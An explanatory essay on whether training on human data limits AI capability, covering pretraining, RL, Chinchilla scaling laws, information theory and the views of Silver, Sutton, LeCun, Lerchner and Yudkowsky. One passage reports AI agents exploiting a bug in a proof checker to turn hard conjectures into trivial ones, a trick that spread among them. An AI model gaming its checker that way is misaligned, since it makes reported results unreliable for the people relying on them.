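# Does learning from human data limit how capable AI can become?

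## What AI systems learn from human data, and where a limit could arise

Most AI systems in wide use today began by learning to predict things that people made, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, captioned pictures and recorded speech. Researchers disagree about whether this limits how capable such systems can become. The concern is that a system that learns by predicting people may become about as capable as people and then stop improving. How serious this concern is depends on what exactly such a system would lack and on how developers build it, since predicting human data is now only part of the process.

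### How developers build a current system

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes fairly fully how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained two models. The larger has 1.02 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which 42 billion are active at any one moment. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of data, here 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The first 27 trillion were text from sources including public web pages, books, academic papers and code, and the remaining 3 trillion mixed in images, video and audio.

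The model is trained by next-token prediction. Given "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text, perhaps "tea". Developers call the resulting model a base model.

Xiaomi next trained the model on material closer to its intended work, including step-by-step records of AI agents doing coding and research tasks. Then came a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. The next phase was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. At each RL step, the model attempted each of 1,568 tasks 16 times, making about 25,000 attempts per step, which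 automatic tests and AI graders scored. This phase cost $2.6 million, and during it the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. RL is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check can determine whether an attempt is correct, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Developers can also improve a system's performance after training by using more computation on each question. The system can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can pursue several hypotheses in parallel. The "Heavy" version described in *Grok 4* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, uses the parallel method. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that a gain achieved with 100 times more computation at the time of use would require about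 10,000 times more computation in RL.

These stages depend on people to very different degrees. Pretraining depends on them almost entirely, and fine-tuning has traditionally depended on them to write example answers or rate answers. In RL, people still choose the tasks and design the checks, but nobody has to demonstrate a solution because the model generates the attempts. Extra computation at the time of use adds no human data except what the system looks up.

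### The shift towards reinforcement learning

By 2026 developers had shifted their emphasis towards RL, though the size of the shift depends on whose figures one uses. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and says developers have since scaled RL instead. In July 2025 xAI claimed to have run RL for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, reports that post-training used more computation than pretraining the underlying model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the computation to additional training and RL combined, a figure that doesn't separate out RL's share.

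These are companies' statements about their own products. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models consume, gives a more modest figure. In the full pipeline it covers, RL took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total, excluding offline data generation. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data company that helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now works mostly on RL. This is a vendor's account, but it suggests that people have moved to another part of the training process rather than left it.

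The share of computation used for each stage of training is a poor guide to where a model's knowledge comes from. Ord estimates that each token carries about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In RL on long problems, the model may produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get back only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit. Ord warns against relying too heavily on this comparison because both figures are upper limits, and one bit about success can be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a forum comment. Even so, a developer could use most of its computation for RL and still have a model whose knowledge comes overwhelmingly from human data.

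RL also needs an adequate model to start from. In experiments with a very small model of 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. When the budget was small, it was better to use more of it for pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak starting model.

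### Measuring what a model has learned

Pretraining comes with a precise measure of success. When the next token arrives, the model's "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that token: one bit if the probability was a half, two bits if it was a quarter. The average surprise per token is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, build on a standard way of splitting it in two:

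H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q)

Here p is the true distribution of the data and q is the model's predictions. H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. D_KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss, which is the additional surprise due to the model's probabilities differing from the true ones.

Suppose that people who write the kettle sentence finish it with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A perfect predictor would assign those probabilities and have an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that assigns 50% to each word would have an average loss of 1 bit. More training on such sentences could remove the extra 0.12 bits but not the other 0.88, because the words before the gap don't determine which word comes next.

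How quickly does the excess shrink as developers spend more? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is a scaling law, and this one goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its findings:

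L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The excess loss is the sum of two penalties, A/N^α for the model's finite size and B/D^β for the finite amount of training data. A and B scale the penalties, and α and β set how fast they fall as N and D grow.

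The 2022 constants are out of date. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the same formula. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and rounding in the published exponents added to the error.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
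|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The correction reduces Chinchilla's estimated room for improvement by roughly a third. The old constants imply that the model, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has an excess loss of about 0.23 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the new ones imply about 0.16.

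Estimates of E warrant some caution for the same reason. Nobody has observed a model at that level. Researchers infer E by extending a curve, and its value holds only for one kind of text split into tokens in one way. The fitting approach remains "widely used", according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but there are alternative formulas. On one large set of training runs, the modified law in *Skaling* (2026) has about half the error of the Chinchilla form within the fitted range and is mostly more accurate beyond it.

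Developers have also stopped following the best-known advice drawn from the Chinchilla work, which is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. However, a smaller model trained on far more data is cheaper to run. Xiaomi trained its smaller model, which has 310 billion parameters, on 48 trillion tokens, or about 155 tokens per parameter.

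If the law holds, adding parameters and data brings the loss ever closer to E but never below it. The loss measures how closely a model's predictions match its data, so E is not a level of ability. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model whose output nobody could tell from an expert's would have to be at least as competent as the expert. But they add that a model can be that competent without its output resembling an expert's. For example, a program can play Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a person's.

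### Three different limits

People who say that human data limits AI may mean any of three things, and arguments for one often give little support to the others.

One possible limit, the **limit of the record**, is that human data leaves out part of what people know, perceive and do. For example, a potter can feel from the drag of wet clay when the wall of a bowl is about to collapse. She may never have put this into words, and no instrument recorded the pressure of her fingers. Pottery manuals describe the steps but not how the clay feels. The loss formula does not measure this limit, because a model with no excess loss on the manuals would still lack whatever they leave out.

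The **limit of the learned model** concerns structure that is present in the data but that training captures only in simplified form. For example, a route planner trained on millions of taxi journeys, each written as a string of turns, might give correct directions from the station to the hospital. Yet a street map drawn from its answers might contain nonexistent bridges and roads that run through buildings. These errors would go unnoticed on ordinary journeys, but the directions would fail when a street was closed. Such a fault is part of the excess loss, but possibly a very small part, because the loss is an average and even a badly wrong map adds little to it if closed streets are rare in the data.

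The last possibility, the **limit of human concepts**, is that a system trained on human data can recombine human ideas but cannot form new basic ones. For example, a physics library that ends just before Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity would contain much of what the theory had to explain, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the experiments that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but not the theory itself. If the limit is real, a model could predict every page of this library and never arrive at relativity.

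*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the term "abstraction barrier" for the hypothesis that this limit constrains current systems. It illustrates the hypothesis with a harder case, a model trained on as many tokens as a modern one but only on knowledge from before Newton, and judges it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. This example combines two limits, because a library from before Newton lacks both the concept of universal gravitation and two centuries of later measurements. The model could therefore fail because it lacked the measurements. The library of 1905 comes closer to isolating the effect of missing concepts.

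The remedies differ as well. Cameras, sensors and robots can fill gaps in the record. A larger model, more data or a better training method might correct a faulty street map. Forming new concepts seems to require a way to derive ideas from raw observation and test them against the world, which Genewein and colleagues suggest may have to come from interactive learning and RL. Showing that larger models learn more accurate street maps therefore does not establish that they could have discovered relativity, and a machine that cannot throw a pot may still be excellent at mathematics.

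### What a ceiling would and would not block

Two milestones come up throughout this dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as their standard. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms large organizations of people across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues say it should, at a minimum, reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

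A ceiling from human data could prevent superintelligence, which requires more than any person can do, without preventing AGI. AGI requires only abilities that people already have, so a system confined to human skills and ideas could in principle reach it.

A limit at "human level" could mean several things. The written record contains the best work of every field, and a system that matched the leading specialist in each would exceed every individual alive. Genewein and colleagues place such a system somewhere between AGI and ASI. The limit could also be lower than AGI. If enough ordinary competence never made it into the record, a system might fall short of the median person at many tasks while surpassing professors at others. A limit on a single system also need not apply to a group, since computers can copy a system exactly and run the copies side by side. Genewein and colleagues allow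 that the abstraction barrier might keep any single system near AGI while a large collective went well past it.

There are three broad views. The first is that systems trained on human data learn a simplified model of people and their ideas, which limits them to at or near human level. The second is that predicting human data well enough requires learning the structure of the world behind it, so the method imposes no limit at human level. Many who hold this view expect RL to make systems more capable still. The third is that where the limit lies hardly matters, because many fast, tireless systems of human ability working together would amount to superintelligence anyway.

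## The case that human data sets a ceiling

Researchers who expect a ceiling disagree about what causes it. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped develop modern reinforcement learning, attribute it to imitation. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text omits most of what people know about the physical world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems may inherit human concepts without learning to form new ones. Only LeCun's argument casts serious doubt on AGI as well as superintelligence.

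### Imitation and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level". They doubt that imitation alone can go much further. A theorem that nobody has proved, or a material that nobody has made, does not appear in any book, so a system cannot learn it by predicting books. They also say that developers have used up most of the best human data or soon will. The argument about unproved theorems could hold even if plenty of good data remained.

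Human judgment can also impose a ceiling later in training. Suppose an AI assistant invents a chocolate cake recipe that includes beetroot. If an expert dislikes the idea and gives the recipe a low rating, training will steer the assistant away from such recipes, even if the cake would have tasted good. Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating "prejudgement", because the expert scores the action before anyone sees its consequences. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which measure what happened. Human feedback can be a grounded reward if it reports a consequence, as when a diner who has eaten the cake says it tasted good.

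Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. An agent that learned to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one that learned from those of 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. They argue that an agent that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", no matter how sophisticated it is.

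"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through sensors and software as well as conversation, and predict the effects of their actions before choosing one. Its main example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another hundred million using a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

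AlphaProof is a favorable case, though, because a proof checker can give a definite answer immediately, and do so a hundred million times. Silver and Sutton also imagine an agent that tries to reduce global warming, with measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. That agent would wait years for a signal and then have to separate its own influence from everyone else's. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and that earlier RL systems failed to get from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes problems without a clear right or wrong answer as perhaps RL's biggest challenge.

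Automatic checks can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. A system that learns from experience doesn't depend on the opinions of human raters, but it can improve only as far as its feedback is accurate.

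The 2025 essay credits human data with giving AI systems a breadth that earlier RL never achieved, and AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. Sutton was more critical of human data in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and he doubted that they are a good starting point for learning from experience. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

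### What text leaves out

LeCun argues that the human record is too limited, and he often supports this by comparing the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. In a March 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a large language model of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens of text. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text.

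The ratio depends heavily on the estimates used. In later talks, LeCun reduced his estimate for the optic nerves to about 2 million bytes per second and raised the amount of text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. With these figures, the child's data and the text corpus are about equal in size, at around 10¹⁴ bytes. His argument still holds because it is mainly about the difference in the kind of data. The child gets that much data in four years through sight alone, and almost none of it is in words.

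The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much anyone learns from them. One frame of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a sentence such as "glass breaks when you drop it" summarizes many observations. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs those parts to depend on the rest. His reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that the number of bytes doesn't measure knowledge. His stronger argument is the potter's problem from the previous section. People know a great deal about materials, forces and movement that they have never needed to write down.

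People born blind receive no data through the optic nerve, yet they reason as well as anyone else, which is an obvious difficulty for any argument that rests on that data. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind to sort and compare animals by how they look. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people about size, shape and texture, but not about color. Sighted people found color the easiest feature to describe, so the blind participants can't simply have memorized descriptions. They seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from facts such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

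This finding supports the view that a system can work out much about the physical world from language. It does not show that language is enough, because a blind child still touches and lifts things, hears them fall and bumps into them. No person has learned from text alone, so human development cannot settle whether a machine could.

Another reply is that developers no longer train on text alone. Xiaomi's larger model, for example, learned partly from images, video and audio. LeCun agrees that systems should learn from video, but he objects to methods that predict every detail of it. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model trained to do so will waste its capacity. He prefers to have a model predict an abstract summary of what comes next, which can omit such details. Assran and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained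 a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could then plan the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

A million hours of video is about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's argument has been awake, and people filmed and uploaded most of it. His argument therefore counts against relying on text, and other human recordings may supply part of what text lacks. They will not supply all of it, because a video of a hand squeezing a sponge doesn't record how hard the hand is squeezing.

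LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which develops models of the physical world. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The comparison of bytes doesn't support a claim this strong, because someone could accept every number in it and still expect a language model to reach that level with video, robot data and RL added to its training.

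### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier could hold systems back even if the record were complete. Genewein and colleagues say that current models have no mechanism for discovering a concept such as force or causality from scratch. The models take such concepts from text, after people have done the hard work of discovering them. People had to extract the concept of force from the behavior of carts, pulleys and falling stones and then test it against further observations, a slow process that Genewein and colleagues say took whole societies millennia.

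If the hypothesis is correct, rapid progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to what comes next. Benchmark questions use concepts that people defined and have answers that people can verify. A model could therefore improve quickly until it had mastered what people know, then slow sharply. Its apparently superhuman abilities would come only from its speed and memory.

The thought experiment about a model trained on pre-Newtonian knowledge is meant to illustrate this. The model would have to reach general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. It would surely fail, but even apart from the missing measurements, that is weak evidence of a difference between machines and people, because no person in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. That took more than two and a half centuries, many people and a long series of new instruments. A fair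 comparison would give the model instruments and time as well, or ask it for only the next step.

Genewein and colleagues present the hypothesis tentatively, as one of several possible sources of friction, and their research agenda lists it as a question for others to investigate. They also include it among known problems, such as hallucination, that have all "improved to some degree" with newer models, though they don't know whether the improvement will continue. If a barrier does exist, they think it might slow progress to the speed of physical experiments without stopping it, because systems would have to test new concepts against the world.

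They credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the report, who bases it on a philosophical argument about consciousness. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation is a description someone applies to a physical process, and that only an agent with experiences can supply it. He asks readers to imagine a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The same series could represent a melody, the melody played backward or a stream of stock prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which. An experiencing agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, has to decide what they stand for.

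Lerchner applies the same idea to concepts. A person forms the concept "red" by extracting what many experiences of red things share. A clustering algorithm can also group the data from red things and find the center of the group. But in his view that center is only a location in a mathematical space, and it becomes a genuine concept only if it is grounded in an experience of red. He therefore holds that computation depends on concepts, concepts on consciousness, and consciousness on physics, so a system cannot gain concepts or consciousness through computation alone.

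Lerchner's paper gives little reason to think such a system would be any less capable. He says that AI simulates the rules for recombining concepts "flawlessly", and he expects highly capable AGI to be a tool without feelings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces his central claims back through several decades of philosophy, including John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. These arguments are about what a computer program can be or feel. Lerchner gives the example of a computer that simulates photosynthesis without producing any glucose, but a computer that simulates a mathematician can produce a proof that people can check and use.

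The same goes for new concepts. Suppose a system finds an unknown quantity in raw data from a physics laboratory and uses it to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Lerchner could consistently deny that the system has a concept, but physicists would still have a new law. To derive a limit on capability from his premise, he would have to show that a system without experience cannot find such quantities, and his argument about the meaning of symbols does not show this.

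Lerchner's premise that discovering concepts requires experience is also hard to reconcile with the remedy that Genewein and colleagues suggest, which is to learn from raw sensor data and interaction with the physical world. Lerchner argues that adding sensors and motors to a computer does not give it experience, because the program still handles only symbols. If his premise were true, a robot scientist would face the same barrier as a chatbot. The empirical hypothesis is more plausible without the philosophy. It is then the claim that training on the products of human thought doesn't teach a system how to form basic concepts, which experiments can test.

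### What information theory rules out

A more general argument for a ceiling holds that a model cannot get more out of human data than people put in. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to support it. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the human record and Z a model trained on that record. If the record is the model's only source of information about X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

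I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality means that the model can contain no more information about the fact than the record does.

The proof takes only a few lines. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

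A model cannot learn a fact from human data if the data neither records nor implies it. Suppose two villagers settled a quarrel in 1302 by tossing a fair coin, and no trace of the result survives. A model that guesses the result has a 50% chance of being right, and making the model larger or letting it reason for longer won't improve those odds. Much of what potters feel in wet clay may likewise be unavailable to a model trained on text, to the extent that the text doesn't imply it.

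But the limit is what the record implies, which can be much more than the people who wrote it understood. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, while a separate group reported that fish oil had roughly the opposite effects. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, a connection no published paper had made. A model that drew such connections across millions of papers could tell people many things that nobody knew, without violating the inequality.

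The inequality is even less of an obstacle to skills that a system can compute from known rules. The number 8,633, for example, is the product of two primes. In information theory, anyone who has the number already has all the information about its factors, because the number determines them. Most people would still need a few minutes to find that they are 89 and 97. For a suitably chosen number with many hundreds of digits, the best publicly known methods would take ordinary computers an impossibly long time. Mutual information does not measure this work, because it counts every consequence of what you know as something you already know.

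Mathematics has many such cases. A short list of axioms determines everything that anyone can prove from them, so a new theorem adds no information in this sense, however hard it was to find. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs contained nothing about mathematics that the axioms had not already fixed, yet working through them made it a much better prover. Board games are similar. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman play from the rules and practice against itself. Silver and Sutton are right that unproved theorems lie outside existing human data, but a system can find them with computation and a way to check its work, without new data about the world.

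A new drug is different because its safety in people may depend on facts that no record contains or implies, in which case somebody has to run a trial. In terms of the inequality, the trial gives the model a second source of information about X, independent of the old record. The case for learning from interaction therefore includes both helping a system use what people already know, as a proof checker does, and adding knowledge that nobody had, as a clinical trial does.

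The inequality only partly supports the abstraction barrier. A pre-Newtonian library contains no record of the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859. Its absence could help explain why a model failed to reach general relativity. But the inequality cannot explain a failure when the relevant evidence is present, as much of it was for special relativity in 1905. Any barrier in that case would have to come from how the system searches for ideas, and better training might change that.

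### What the arguments predict

If Silver and Sutton are right, systems trained only to imitate should level off at about the competence of the people they imitate, and further gains should come mostly where feedback measures consequences. AI should therefore improve faster at mathematics and programming than at work such as policy advice, where human judges decide what counts as good. The Decoder observed in 2025 that the latest reasoning models were much stronger at mathematics than earlier ones but not necessarily better at knowledge or creative tasks. This fits the prediction, but it could also be because companies concentrated on tasks that are easy to grade. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model on the same task, rewarding some according to ratings experts give before the outcomes are known and others according to the measured outcomes. A model that imitated a group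 of people and outperformed all of them would be evidence against the argument.

They deny that imitation alone will produce superintelligence, but their argument does not rule out AGI. A system competent at most of what people do would already be close to AGI, and they expect learning from experience to take systems further.

If LeCun is right, more text will do little for problems that depend on unwritten physical knowledge, such as whether a particular stack of wet dishes will slide, while video and robot data will help a good deal. If a model trained only on text handled unfamiliar physical situations as well as people do, that would be strong evidence against him. The implications for AGI depend on how many cognitive tasks require this knowledge. Tax law requires very little of it, but planning how to get a piano down a narrow staircase requires a lot, even if the planner never touches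 the piano. If many tasks are like planning the piano move, a system trained on text alone could fall short of AGI, and developers would have to give it other kinds of data.

The abstraction barrier is harder to test, because new results alone can't refute it. Genewein and colleagues borrow the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one, and they place AI's new theorems and AlphaGo's most famous move mainly on the exploring side. If the hypothesis is right, larger models will keep getting better at exploration but still fail to produce concepts as basic as force. The most direct test is to train a model without a concept or anything written after it appeared, as researchers try to do with vintage language models, and see whether the model can arrive at the concept from the evidence people had at the time. Persistent failure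 by models that were otherwise excellent at physics would be much stronger evidence for the barrier than failure by a small model, which might simply lack ordinary ability.

The barrier does not prevent AGI, since very few people ever come up with a new basic concept. Genewein and colleagues think scaling up pretraining alone will fall short of AGI, but for other reasons, such as current models' inability to keep learning after training.

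## The case that predicting human data has no human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, disputes the common view that training a system to predict human writing won't make it more capable than the writers. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task isn't limited to the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it.

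### Why prediction can be harder than writing

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write such a list without being able to factor anything, by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them, and writing "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting that line sees 8633 first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict 89.

With primes of 300 digits each, a computer can still produce the line in a moment, but factoring the product is no longer feasible. A model that could only guess the digits of the first prime would have a loss of about 690 nats on them, or 2.3 nats per digit. A model that could factor the product would have almost no loss, provided the list always puts the smaller prime first. All 690 nats are excess loss, because the product determines its factors.

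*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) measured a milder version of this asymmetry in ordinary language. The paper compared pairs of identical models trained on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. In principle, the total uncertainty is the same in both directions. For example, an equation picked at random from the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, written like "3 × 4 = 12", has about 4.4 nats of uncertainty either way. When it is read forwards, all of that uncertainty is in the two factors, and when it is read backwards, the uncertainty is spread over the digits of the answer and one of the factors.

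Real models were slightly worse at predicting text backwards than forwards. On English text, a model with 405 million parameters had a loss of 2.88 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, and the gap in French was larger. Since a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions, the backward English model's loss was at least 0.022 nats per token above the lowest achievable. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which the gap depends on how hard it is to factor numbers.

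Yudkowsky gives several other examples. A web page may list hashes, which are codes computed from texts, each followed by the text that produced it. Anyone can compute the hash from the text, but recovering the text from the hash, as a model must to predict it, may be extremely hard. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours or days writing text that a model has to predict one token at a time, with perhaps 200 sequential steps of computation per token. This limit makes the model's task harder than the writer's, but it also makes the model less likely to succeed.

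He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54, a model that predicts "54" need not be bad at arithmetic, just as an actress playing the pupil can give the wrong answer on stage while knowing the right one. This is possible, but a model could also predict a habitual mistake by multiplying in the same faulty way, and that may well be easier to learn. If the mistake was a random slip, predicting it would be a matter of luck.

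Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on his post objected that people also face tasks with no upper limit on difficulty, and that knowing how hard a task is does little to predict how well a particular system will do it. In reply, he defended a narrower claim, that being a human is not enough to solve the training task. One commenter argued that training to predict text keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. This version is hard to dispute, and it is enough to support the case against a built-in ceiling.

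### The world behind the text

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument from the people who write text to everything they write about. "GPT-N" stands for some future language model. The post rejects the view that a model can predict the internet without knowing anything that people don't. On that view, a model doesn't need to know the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows it and so it doesn't appear on the internet. The same seems to go for proofs that no mathematician can find.

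The reply is that people are only the last step in the process that produces text. For example, people post records of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. A human may have typed in the moves, but Stockfish chose them, so a model would have to play at Stockfish's level to predict them well. A user could then use that skill by prompting the model with a heading that names two Stockfish engines and some opening moves, then playing the move it predicts next. The post claims only that human typists don't prevent a language model from learning to play this well, not that a model can learn to do so.

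Scientific papers may be a more important case. The methods section describes an experiment and the results section reports what happened. As a commenter on the post pointed out, scientists who could predict the results wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. A model that reliably predicted results from methods would therefore give correct answers about chemistry or medicine that the researchers did not have when they began. Human data contains many experimental results that nobody could have predicted, though it may contain no undiscovered proofs.

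The pseudonymous writer janus, who describes language models as simulators of the processes that produce text, argues more broadly that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by what all the examples imply together ("the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum"), not by the best single example. In the taxi case from the first section, thousands of journeys that each cover part of the way from the station to the hospital could determine the shortest route, even if no driver ever took it. janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be easy.

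Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a March 2023 interview with Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People act as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that predicts people well enough has to learn about those too.

### How the scaling view expects learning to proceed

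These arguments support the scaling view of what happens as developers train larger models on more data. A small model learns which words tend to appear together. Proponents say that once a model has learned these easy statistics, its loss can fall further only if it represents what produced the text, such as the rules of a game or the course of a disease. Since the loss keeps falling as models grow, they expect larger models to recover more of this structure.

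*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, illustrates the idea with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. One history describes a bat farmer who came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude model can predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough".

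Suppose, though, that only half of these patients develop a fever, namely those who handled bats more than five days before the cough began. A model that predicts fever from the overall rate alone will have an average loss of 0.69 nats per prediction, and learning the five-day rule would reduce that loss to almost zero. The doctors didn't need to know the rule to write the records, because they only had to write down what happened.

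*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that a predictor can learn structure that the process behind the data never used. It uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each cell of a grid is on or off at the next step. The rules refer only to cells and their neighbors, but over many steps they produce larger patterns, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computing power could apply the rules over and over, but one with limited power would do better to learn what kinds of objects appear and how they behave, and so would learn concepts that are absent from the rules.

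A larger model can also lower its loss without learning the underlying structure, so the scaling view goes too far in treating such learning as the only way. Easy statistics take a very long time to run out, and the model can keep memorizing names and quotations or collecting thousands of narrow rules that each work in a few situations. In the medical example, it might learn that patients from one clinic usually develop a fever and patients from another don't, without learning anything about incubation. Experiments are needed to tell how far models actually learn the underlying structure, and a later section discusses them.

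Some supporters compare next-token prediction to how the brain learns. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander cites predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, prediction can produce general intelligence in at least one kind of system. But brains differ from language models in their structure and in what they predict, and a child can also test predictions by acting on the world.

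### Why real training may not get there

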